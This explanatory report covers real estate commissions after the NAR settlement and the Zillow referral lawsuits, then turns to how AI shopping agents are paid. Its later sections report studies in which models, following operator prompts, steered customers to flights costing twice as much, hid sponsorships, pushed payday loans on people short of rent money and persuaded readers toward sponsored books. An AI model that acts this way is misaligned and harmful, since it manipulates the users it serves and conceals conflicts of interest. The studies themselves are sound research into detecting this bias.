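Some economists expected large changes. Banerjee and Paciorek cite Kim's estimate that commissions would fall by at least half if sellers no longer paid buyers' agents and the market set the fees. Greg Buchak and colleagues, whom they also cite, warn that cheaper transactions would make owning a home more valuable and so push up house prices. Existing owners would gain, but new buyers could find homes less affordable.

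So far, commissions have hardly moved. Redfin, a brokerage and website, reported an average buyer's agent commission of 2.43 percent in early 2024, around the time NAR announced the settlement. The average fell to 2.36 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and rose to 2.42 percent a year later. On a $500,000 home, that is a drop of $350 followed by a rise of $300.

The dip in 2024 is weak evidence that the new rules worked even briefly. The quarter ran from July to September, and the rules took effect in mid-August. Since a sale usually closes a month or more after the parties sign the contract, most of these buyers had probably made their deals under the old rules. News of the verdict and settlement may have encouraged some people to bargain, or the dip may be noise.

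In the data that Federal Reserve economists Banerjee and Paciorek used, the commission rates advertised in listings were already falling by about 0.011 percentage points a year before the lawsuits ended. At that pace, they would have dropped by 0.016 points between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Redfin's average dropped by 0.01 points over that period. The levels aren't comparable because the two sources measure different things, but the Redfin figures don't suggest that the settlement sped up the decline.

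An average of agents' fees leaves out buyers who go without an agent. If the new agreements led many buyers to do so, total spending on buyers' agents could fall while the average rate stayed the same. The average could also stay the same if buyers who bargain well paid less and those who sign whatever they are given paid more. The average does show that the typical fee has not come close to halving.

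A national average can't isolate the effect of the rules because they began almost everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected market for comparison. Housing demand also weakened in 2025. Sellers are more willing to pay a buyer's agent when homes sell slowly, so weaker demand could have pushed commissions up while the new rules pushed them down.

### Why so little changed

The most likely reason is that sellers still usually pay the buyer's agent. A buyer who paid a 2.5 percent fee directly on a $500,000 home would need another $12,500 in cash at closing, because mortgage lenders don't normally let buyers add the fee to the loan. If the seller pays the fee and raises the price by $12,500, the buyer can borrow most of it. With a 10 percent down payment, the buyer needs only $1,250 more at closing. So buyers and sellers can both prefer the old arrangement, even when agents don't steer buyers.

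That arrangement also gives the buyer less reason to bargain over the fee. If the seller covers it, a buyer who gets the agent to accept 2 percent instead of 2.5 saves the seller $2,500. The buyer benefits only if the seller lowers the price in return, and the person best placed to negotiate that is the agent whose fee would fall.

Buyers might not negotiate much anyway. Many don't know that they can, and the agreement often comes up when they are about to see a house they like, so few will compare agencies' prices first. The new forms must say that fees are negotiable, but the state laws give little reason to expect that this will make buyers bargain hard.

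Barry and colleagues note that buyers' agents can generally still see commission offers, although the MLS no longer lists them. This access probably matters too. Phoning each listing agent takes longer than reading a number on a screen, which should discourage some steering. But a buyer seriously considers only a handful of homes, so an agent who wants to can learn the commissions in less than an hour.

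Sellers' fear of steering can also outlast the old rules. Until enough sellers offer buyers' agents little or nothing and still sell without trouble, listing agents can keep warning that low commissions will drive those agents to steer their clients elsewhere.

The industry's explanation is instead that buyers' agents are worth what they cost. Buyers can now refuse to sign at 2.5 percent, so if most accept, that is some evidence for the industry's view. A first-time buyer may benefit greatly from an agent who arranges the inspection, spots an underpriced house or talks them out of a bad one. The amount above the old British or Australian fee is therefore not necessarily all overcharge.

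Value alone doesn't explain the pattern of fees, though. In 2022, about half of the listings in the New York area offered exactly 2 percent, while the most common rate nationally was 3 percent. Agents' work is unlikely to be worth a third less in New York, or to be worth the same percentage to nearly everyone in one city. Banerjee and Paciorek suggest that local norms matter because sellers and buyers are worse off if they depart from them.

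Fees have also grown with house prices. Real median prices almost doubled after 1995 while the average commission rate offered fell by only about a tenth, so the fee on a typical home rose by roughly 70 to 80 percent after inflation. Banerjee and Paciorek calculate that higher prices could account for more than half of the fall in the rate. Competition from the internet could therefore have lowered the rate only slightly.

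High fees don't necessarily make agents rich. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, whom Banerjee and Paciorek cite, found that when house prices rise and commission rates don't fall, more people become agents and each sells fewer homes. An agent may then need $7,500 from a sale to cover the months without one. That agent can truthfully say the fee barely pays for their time, even though a market with fewer agents could provide the same service for less.

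The evidence best fits a combination of seller payment and weak bargaining, with fear of steering keeping commissions at the usual rate. The settlement made the fee easier for buyers to see, but sellers still paid it in most cases. The Seattle experience and the state laws had both suggested that such partial changes would do little. The long-run effect could be larger, because offering a low commission becomes safer for a seller as more neighbors do the same.

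### Zillow's referral fees and its own lender

Payments other than the seller's commission can also influence a buyer's agent. Many buyers now find their agent through Zillow, which charges agents for introductions. Two sets of plaintiffs allege that Zillow has used its control of these referrals to make agents send buyers to its own mortgage company, Zillow Home Loans. Zillow denies wrongdoing, and neither case has reached trial.

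Stephanie Dupuis, an agent in Washington State, sued Zillow in January 2026 on behalf of other agents. She alleges that Zillow took 40 percent of the commission on sales that came from its referrals (Larsen, 2026, *Zillow Must Face Antitrust Claims From Agent*). She also alleges that Zillow rated agents partly on how many clients they got pre-approved for a Zillow loan. Agents with low ratings got fewer referrals and risked removal from the program.

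If the allegations are true, agents have a strong incentive to protect their ratings. On a $500,000 sale with a 2.5 percent commission, Zillow would take $5,000 of the $12,500. An agent who keeps 60 percent of the rest would earn $4,500. Ten such sales a year would bring in $45,000, and the agent could lose all of it if their rating fell.

Suppose another lender would charge a client a quarter of a percentage point less on a $400,000 mortgage, saving the client about $1,000 in the first year. The agent would gain nothing from that saving and would lose a pre-approval that counted toward the rating. The client would have trouble detecting the conflict, because the agent receives no separate payment for recommending the more expensive loan and is instead rewarded later with introductions to other buyers.

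The 40 percent charge could also affect commissions. If an agent cut the fee from 2.5 to 2 percent, the firm would keep $6,000 after Zillow's share instead of $7,500. A firm that gives up 40 percent of its revenue from a sale has less room to compete on price. The plaintiffs haven't shown that this happened, but a platform that helps buyers search for homes could keep agents' fees high in this way.

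Home buyers brought the other case, which combines two lawsuits known as *Taylor* and *Armstrong*. They allege that agents steered them to Zillow Home Loans and that they overpaid for their mortgages. They rely partly on the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), a federal law that prohibits paying for referrals to mortgage lenders and other services involved in closing a sale. But it generally allows real estate agents and brokers to pay each other for referring clients.

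Judge James Robart, who is hearing both cases, dismissed the buyers' claims in July 2026. *Zillow wins dismissal of RESPA claims in Flex referrals case* (Han, 2026) reports that the buyers lacked standing to sue over the referral fees because they hadn't paid those fees themselves. Robart also rejected the claim that Zillow had deceived them. His reasoning, quoted in *Plaintiffs in Dismissed Zillow Class-Action Attempt to Reopen Lawsuit* (Larsen, 2026), was that Zillow disclosed the practices in its terms of use and other notices, and that the buyers hadn't shown that a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled.

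The judge allowed the plaintiffs to try again. In August they filed an amended complaint that added two people who had bought homes in 2026 and dropped the remaining brokerages as defendants. Zillow then asked for a final dismissal (McNamara, 2026, *Zillow files motion to dismiss third amended RESPA complaint*).

The agents have had more success. On September 28, 2026, Robart let the whole Dupuis case proceed, including the claim of illegal tying, which means using power over one product to make customers take another. Dupuis had standing partly for allegedly paying about $500 a month for Zillow's client-management software after Zillow made it compulsory. The judge also found it plausible that agents weren't really free to leave and that Zillow had market power, citing an alleged share of 61 to 64 percent.

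At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Zillow says buyers choose their own agents and lenders, and in October it asked Robart to reconsider, arguing that the ruling relied on cases that don't apply, according to Law360's *Zillow Says Court Misread Case Law In Realtors' Antitrust Suit*. The agents' case has gone further largely because they can point to money they paid Zillow. A buyer whose agent recommended a worse mortgage would first have to find out what the better one would have cost.

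## How AI buying agents are paid and how payment can reach the recommendation

Zillow earns money from the agents whom home buyers meet through its website. OpenAI can similarly earn money from the sellers whom users find through ChatGPT, its AI assistant. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy.

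The operator of an AI buying agent, the company that runs it, can charge users a subscription, take a commission from sellers, sell advertising, or be a retailer selling its own stock. OpenAI has tried the first three with ChatGPT, and Walmart sells to ChatGPT users through its own app.

### Subscriptions

A subscription is the closest equivalent to a home buyer paying their own agent. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans see no ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Since November 2026, Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to let ChatGPT's agents, called "dots", buy things for them through ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "for now", so it has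 no direct reason to prefer one seller's dishwasher to another's.

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users, or about one in twelve. Some of them are on Go, a cheaper plan that still carries ads.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of Claude, its AI assistant. Excluding ads removes one source of seller money, but a company with no ads could still take commissions.

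### Commissions at checkout

In April 2025, OpenAI said it accepted no payment for placing products in ChatGPT and earned no commission on purchases, as TechSpot reported. Five months later it launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), merchants paid "a small fee" on each completed purchase, and the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed.

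OpenAI's fee for merchants on Shopify, which hosts online stores, was to be 4 percent from January 26, 2026. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* compares this with the 15 percent that Amazon typically charges outside sellers. On a $600 dishwasher, OpenAI would have earned $24 and Amazon $90.

The commission didn't last. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the feature hadn't been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts instead. Several people who had worked on it said in Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) that it was removed because it didn't drive sales. TechInformed noted that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout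 to approved partners.

In less than a year, OpenAI began taking a commission and then mostly stopped. It gave commercial reasons for stopping, unrelated to biased advice, so it could well bring commissions back if agents start to complete more purchases.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Amazon's advertisers have also been able to buy ChatGPT ads since September (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

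The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter those answers. By default, the model has no information about which ad the user is looking at. The ad system chooses ads based on their relevance to the conversation, their expected results and the advertisers' bids.

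Other companies started earlier. Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google added them to its AI search summaries in 2024. Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024. Brands paid to have a question suggested to users, and Perplexity's model wrote the answer. Perplexity later backed away from advertising.

### Retailers' own assistants

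A retailer's assistant earns money for its operator on almost anything the user buys from that retailer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, point out that shopping and travel assistants from companies such as Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com already have to balance pleasing users against making a profit.

Some of these assistants now operate inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, Walmart introduced an app there that lets users link their accounts, use Walmart's loyalty program and pay through Walmart. A user who asks ChatGPT to recommend a dishwasher and follows a result into this app moves from something like a buyer's agent to something like a listing agent.

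Smaller sellers can do much the same with Business Agents, which OpenAI launched in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that these agents must disclose that they are AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. ChatGPT labels chats with Business Agents and keeps these chats separate from its own answers. A business can pay for an ad that leads to its agent, but OpenAI says paying doesn't change how often ChatGPT recommends the business.

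Labels may not be enough to make clear whom an agent works for. Home buyers used to mistake the seller's agents for their own, and shoppers could easily make the same mistake with a friendly chat window that answers questions about noise levels and delivery dates.

### From the request to the payment

When a user asks for a quiet dishwasher for less than $700, payments from sellers could affect the purchase at several points. For most of these points, OpenAI's published terms describe no such influence.

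The first is the catalogue, the set of products the agent can find. Shopify merchants are in ChatGPT's catalogue automatically, and retailers such as Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot have connected theirs. OpenAI tells merchants who want to be sure of appearing in its more detailed "shopping research" to let its systems access their sites. But Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and in November 2026 United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets.

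None of these gaps depends on a payment to OpenAI. But an operator could charge sellers for inclusion, or quietly drop those that didn't pay. OpenAI already warns that ChatGPT may not show every available product, so a user would have trouble telling whether a product was missing because its seller hadn't paid.

ChatGPT chooses which products to show and, when the user selects one, lists the merchants that sell it. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products based on the user's request and information such as price, reviews and product descriptions. It orders merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its main seller.

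While Instant Checkout was running, OpenAI also listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" as a factor in how it ordered merchants. Of OpenAI's documented practices, this came closest to letting payment affect a ranking. Merchants paid the fee only on sales through Instant Checkout, so if two shops sold the same dishwasher at the same price, the one that would pay OpenAI could be listed first. OpenAI said the purpose was to improve the user's experience, and buying in two taps is convenient, but users could not tell from the order whether OpenAI was rewarding convenience or revenue.

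OpenAI's description of its rankings has also changed. In what appears to be an earlier version of its shopping page, OpenAI said that product results weren't "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In the apparently newer version, it says only that they "are not ads". OpenAI rewrote other parts of the page too, so the omission doesn't show that partnerships now influence the results. But it has large partners whose interests it might consider, including Amazon, which announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026.

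A merchant can pay to influence a ranking without paying the agent's operator. In 2025, PPC Land reported that outside data providers largely determined the order in which ChatGPT listed merchants. If one of those providers had sold better positions, ChatGPT would have passed on the bias, while OpenAI would have earned nothing and might not have known. Nobody has shown that this happened. Position could matter a great deal, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI shopping agents it tested chose products partly by where they appeared on the page.

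### Instructions, training and wording

An operator can also tell the model what to prefer. Chatbots usually work under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. One sentence in it could name the brands that pay a commission and tell the model to favor them. Wu and colleagues put this kind of request into the system prompt of a simulated flight-booking assistant, and most of the models they tested followed it often enough to cost users money. OpenAI says that advertisers can't shape ChatGPT's answers, which would rule out such an instruction on their behalf, but outsiders can't verify this.

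Training could produce the same bias without any instruction in the system prompt, so an inspector who read the prompt would not find it. Developers adjust a model by rewarding some responses over others. If the reward went up whenever a user bought something, the model could learn to sound more certain than it should, or to stop mentioning that the user's old dishwasher only needs a new seal. If the reward went up with the operator's revenue, the model could learn to favor the brands that pay the operator.

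Advertising could also affect answers indirectly, through training. Someone who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on the ad below it, so a company that trained its model to increase ad revenue might end up with vaguer answers, even if advertisers had no say in them. OpenAI says it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue and doesn't optimize for time spent. It reports evaluating its shopping research model on how accurately the model cites product details, which gives no advantage to sellers who pay. It hasn't described using revenue or completed sales as a training reward.

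Even when the right products are on the list, their descriptions can influence the choice. An agent might call the sponsored dishwasher "whisper-quiet" and give the other one's noise level in decibels, or it might leave out a flaw. ChatGPT writes its own short labels for products, and OpenAI cautions that "Budget-friendly" might only mean that reviewers often mention good value. The terms don't let sellers buy these labels, but sellers can try to influence an agent for free by rewriting their product descriptions. Doing so increased sales significantly in a quarter of the experiments Allouah and colleagues ran.

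### The default at checkout

By the time the user is ready to pay, the choice has usually been narrowed to one product from one merchant. The first price ChatGPT shows is typically from the first merchant on its list, and OpenAI says it may not be the lowest available. A user who opens the product's details may find a cheaper merchant with a "Best price" label. Someone who doesn't look could pay $640 for a dishwasher that another shop sells for $610. An operator that took commissions could exploit this by putting a paying merchant first, or by adding an extended warranty that the user would have to remove from the order.

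ChatGPT Wallet's approval step protects users against purchases they didn't want. It is less useful against biased advice, because the user approves an item and a total without necessarily seeing the alternatives. The record of what the user approved would help in a dispute over an unauthorized order, but not in one over a better dishwasher that the agent never mentioned. OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. An agent with a $700 limit could then choose the $640 offer without the user looking at the price.

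### How a small bias changes the choice

An agent can care much more about the user than about the operator's revenue and still give biased advice. Imagine that it scores equally good products by

score = −price + w × operator's revenue

Here w is how many dollars of the user's money the agent would give up to earn the operator one more dollar. (In the earlier model of paid advice, w stood for the adviser's gain from a good match.) If w is zero, the agent always picks the cheapest product.

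A $100 product that pays no commission scores −100. An equally good product that costs $102 and pays a 10 percent commission earns the operator $10.20, so it scores −102 + 10.2w and wins once w is more than about 0.2 (2 divided by 10.2). If the second product cost $120, the commission would be $12 and the product would win only if w was above about 1.67 (20 divided by 12), which means the agent would have to value the operator's money more than the user's.

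More generally, a product with price P and commission rate c beats the $100 product when

P < 100 ÷ (1 − w × c)

This gives the highest price at which the agent would still recommend the product that pays:

| Weight on revenue (w) | 4% commission | 10% commission | 15% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $100.81 | $102.04 | $103.09 |
| 0.5 | $102.04 | $105.26 | $108.11 |
| 1 | $104.17 | $111.11 | $117.65 |
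| 2 | $108.70 | $125.00 | $142.86 |

The bias therefore appears first when two products are nearly tied, which is also when users are least likely to notice it. Few people would complain about an extra $2, and anyone who did could be told that the more expensive product had slightly better reviews. But a million such purchases would cost users $2 million and bring the operator $10.2 million. Tests can also miss the bias if the products they compare are not nearly tied. At a 10 percent commission, an agent with a w of 0.5 would pass any test in which the sponsored product cost $110 or more.

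If every seller paid the same 10 percent, the agent would go back to choosing the cheapest of several equally good products, unless w was 10 or more. But it would still be too ready to recommend spending. With a w of 1, it would treat a $100 product as costing $90, and so would recommend it to someone who valued it at only $91. Real estate buyers' agents have a similar incentive, even when commissions are equal.

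No operator has published a formula like this, and a real model may not weigh money so consistently. But researchers can estimate something similar from a model's behavior. Wu and colleagues told models the commission rate (1, 10 or 20 percent) and the user's wealth, then used a regression to estimate how much weight each model gave to the company's revenue.

### How AI agents differ from human brokers

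A human broker personally receives part of the commission and knows this when choosing which houses to show. With an AI buying agent, the operator receives the money and the model receives none. The operator's financial interest affects the advice only if something connects the two, such as an instruction, a ranking rule or a training reward. The operator can therefore keep seller payments from influencing recommendations, which is hard to do with human brokers. For example, it can sell ads without giving the model that advises buyers any information about who bought them.

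The same separation removes some of the protection that clients get from human agents. A broker may still show a client a low-commission house out of conscience, or because the client is a friend's sister. Thousands of brokers make that decision separately, so some buyers will see the house. With an AI agent, a few people at one company can decide for all its users. Models sometimes put the user first despite the operator's instructions, but how often varies by model, and the operator chooses the model.

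Scale also makes accidents more serious. When Google replaced a preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the new version bought a substantially different mix of products in their simulated store. As far as anyone knows, nobody had paid for the change. If most people shopped through one agent, an update like this would suddenly bring some sellers many new customers and take many away from others. But an operator that found a bias could correct it for every user at once, whereas under NAR's new rules, real estate agents across the country had to change their habits.

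AI agents are much easier to test than human brokers. In a paired test, a researcher can repeat a request, change one seller's commission and see whether the recommendation changes. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 randomized scenarios for each type of product, varying prices, ratings and positions on the page.

Outsiders can't test everything, however. They usually don't know which sellers pay, so they may not know what to vary. ChatGPT also uses what it remembers about a user, so a new test account may get different recommendations from those given to someone who has used it for two years. The operator can see much more, because it can keep records of which products the agent considered and dropped. No brokerage has such records for the houses its agents decided not to mention.

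Users of AI shopping agents see even less of what their agent leaves out than home buyers do. A family looking for a house in one town might have thirty candidates, and can browse them on Zillow or notice a sign while driving past. A person shopping for a phone case has thousands, and asked the agent to avoid looking through them all. Users also have less reason to check the agent's advice, because spending a weekend on it makes sense for a $500,000 home but not for a $102 purchase.

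Product prices are easier to check than house prices. A dishwasher model is the same in every shop, so a user can find out in a minute whether $640 is too much, but it is much harder to tell whether a different model would have been better.

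## Tests of AI agents that serve a user and a paying seller

Outsiders can't see how a company's shopping agent treats paying sellers, but they can build their own agent and choose its sponsors. Wu and colleagues did this in April 2026 with 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website, helping a customer who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day.

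### A booking assistant with sponsors

The model had to choose between two economy flights with similar schedules, one on a sponsoring airline for $1,200 to $1,500 and the other for $500 to $699. The system prompt listed three sponsors and included an instruction to favor them. In one version, the instruction was worded "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". Two other wordings made no significant difference. The prompt also included an instruction to give helpful advice, and it did not rule out the cheaper flight.

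Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting. In the first version of the study, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. A customer who booked the expensive flight would have paid about $750 more for much the same trip.

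Press reports from June 2026 give a lower count of models that favored the sponsor, though still a majority. Landes, in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers*, reports 15 of 23, and Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) has "all but eight". Both may have used a revised version of the study or misread its separate finding that 8 models stayed above 50 percent when the customer seemed to be poor.

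### When the customer has already chosen

In another test, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 94 percent of trials when it reasoned first. The study's figures for Claude 4.5 Opus are inconsistent, with 28 percent for poorer customers and 50 percent for richer ones in the text, but rates between 56 and 90 percent in a table.

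In Wu and colleagues' test of AI travel agents, the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the one the customer wanted. GPT-4o judged whether each reply described the sponsored flight more favorably than the other. Because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, honest replies should have favored the sponsored flight at most half the time. Among replies that mentioned it, Grok 4.1 Fast favored it in 95 percent and Qwen-3 Next in 66 percent. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never favored it.

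The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed prices 21 percent of the time on average, though older models such as GPT-3.5 accounted for much of that. Models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of these replies. Claude 4.5 Opus used neutral wording but left out the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time. The system prompt contained no instruction to disclose or hide the sponsorship.

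### Homework help and payday loans

Wu and colleagues also ran tests with sponsors that the user didn't need or that would probably harm the user. The system prompt instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". When a user wanted help with a math problem, every model solved it. GPT-5.1 never went on to recommend a sponsored study service such as Chegg, but Claude 4.5 Opus did in 25 percent of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent.

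The results were very different when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make high-cost short-term loans. Users wrote that they were short of money for needs such as rent or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1 percent of replies, while every other model, including GPT-5.1, did so in at least 60 percent. So a model that does well on one kind of conflict may do badly on another.

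### Richer customers and models that reason

The models also received a short description of the customer, such as a neurosurgeon, a partner at a consulting firm, a fast-food worker or a warehouse worker. Most models recommended the expensive flight less often to the poorer customers, and Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to them. Customers who sounded rich therefore got worse advice from these models.

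The two groups differed in their reasons for travel as well as in wealth. The poorer customers had urgent reasons, such as a relative who had lost a caregiver, while the richer ones were mostly going to concerts, retreats or vacations. The models may have been responding partly to these reasons.

Reasoning before answering widened the gap between richer and poorer customers. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to richer customers by 17.5 percentage points on average and lowered the rate for poorer customers by 9 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but favored the sponsor more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

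### How much the commission mattered

When Wu and colleagues varied the commission rate and the customer's wealth, they modeled the customer's gain from a flight as its value minus its price divided by the customer's wealth. The company's gain was a basic profit plus the commission. If value and basic profit are the same for both flights, they cancel out, which leaves

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

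Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a higher number means a more likely recommendation. α is the model's general lean toward the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's revenue. Dividing the price difference by the customer's wealth makes it count for less when the customer is richer. For example, $700 is a tenth of what a customer with $7,000 has and a thousandth of what a customer with $700,000 has.

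Most models had a high α, and most took some account of the customer's wealth. They responded much less consistently to the commission. γ was only 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro and slightly negative for Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning. The models seem to have reacted more to the request to favor sponsors than to the size of the commission. But some already recommended the sponsor nearly every time, so a higher commission could hardly have raised their rates.

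An agent that put a fixed weight on each dollar of revenue, as in the scoring formula for dishwashers and other products, would respond to a higher commission. These models mostly didn't respond reliably, so the formula better describes a ranking system that an operator has tuned for revenue than a chatbot with a sponsor list in its prompt.

When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21 percent of the time on average. The rate rose to about 32 percent when customers couldn't afford either. Among customers who could afford neither, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive ticket to 93 percent of the poorer-sounding ones and all the richer-sounding ones.

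### Telling the model to put the customer first

An operator could try to prevent this by instructing the model to act only in the customer's best interests. When Wu and colleagues added that instruction to a system prompt that still included the sponsor list, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped completely.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini got worse under nearly every added instruction, even one to serve only the customer. Their rates often rose to more than 90 percent. One guess is that they treated the sponsor list as a guide to what was good for customers. An operator that adds such an instruction needs to test it on the model it uses.

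A request from the user worked much better. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on two OpenAI models and ten models with downloadable weights. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models and from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the others.

A table puts the $1,300 fare next to the $600 one, but it can't show a flight the operator has left out. It will probably also help less when the options differ in ways that are hard to show in a column. Maier and colleagues see no similar fix for payday loans, which the twelve models they tested promoted in 79 to 100 percent of trials.

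They conclude that the original findings hold up, but their numbers are lower. Only three of their twelve models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. GPT-4o did so in 45 percent of trials, compared with a baseline of at least 71 percent in the original study. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies.

The replication also shows how grading errors can distort such a test. In one early attempt, the model judging the replies ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 percent or so. In another, the judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which included the word "sponsoring", copied from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure, so the measured rate of concealment was 3 percent instead of about 96 percent.

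### An instruction is not a commission

These experiments involved no real payments, and the models had nothing to gain. The tests measure whether a model will favor sponsors when its operator asks it to, not whether operators who take sellers' money will ask. A buyer's agent who hides a low-commission house is acting out of self-interest, while the models in the flight test are more like new employees whose manager has given them a list of partners to promote.

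A model that favors sponsors only because it was instructed to should stop once the operator deletes the list of sponsors, but it might continue if it learned the bias in training. Wu and colleagues tested only prompts and leave training to later work.

It's also debatable whether a booking site's assistant should be neutral. Customers in a shop expect the staff to promote some products, and an airline website is a kind of shop. This argument is weaker when the assistant doesn't mention the sponsorship, and it wouldn't apply to a general assistant like ChatGPT that people consult as an adviser.

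The prices in the test were also extreme. A company that wanted to keep its customers would be unlikely to push flights at twice the going price. Wu and colleagues didn't test flights that cost nearly the same, when even a slight bias can decide the choice.

### How often people follow the advice

A biased recommendation matters only if people act on it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalog. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

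| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

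The accuracy column gives the share of books named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, since someone choosing at random would have picked one 20 percent of the time. The persuasive chatbot had a large effect, leading about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book on the search page to choose a sponsored one.

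Labels and a warning reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. This drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a drop of about 12 points, so the labels may have had some effect. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book, even though the chatbot's screen marked it as sponsored.

Only 22 percent of people who used the unlabeled persuasive chatbot reported bias, though most of those who did could name the promoted books. Users detected the chatbot that hid its intent even less often, but it was also less persuasive, so an operator that wants to avoid detection may have to give up some sales.

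The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how strongly a chatbot can influence a choice than of how much harm it does. When offered $1 instead of the book, 30 to 39 percent of participants in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group.

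People may also be easier to persuade about a free e-book than about a $700 dishwasher. But they have fewer ways to judge a dishwasher before buying it, so the opposite could be true.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. That is surprising for Claude Opus 4.5, which had mostly passed over the expensive flights in the study by Wu and colleagues. One possible reason is that promoting a random novel does no obvious harm, unlike promoting a ticket at double the price. The instruction to persuade was also more forceful than the sponsor list in the flight test.

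*Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues; described in AIhub, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared chatbots with no ads, hidden ads and labeled ads. The 179 participants did everyday tasks without knowing that the study was about advertising. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, the chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-counting app as if the advice were neutral. Users rated a version that served ads as more helpful.

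### Influence before the recommendation

An operator can favor a sponsor even if the model that makes the final recommendation has no information about the sponsorship. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how this could happen through the questions an assistant asks.

Suppose the sponsored dishwasher is the quietest on the market but often breaks down. The assistant asks how much noise bothers the user but never asks about reliability. A second model then picks the sponsored dishwasher because it best fits the user's answers. The study uses simulated shoppers, so it can show how this method works but not whether any company uses it. To prevent it, an operator would have to keep sponsorship from influencing the questions as well as the final choice.

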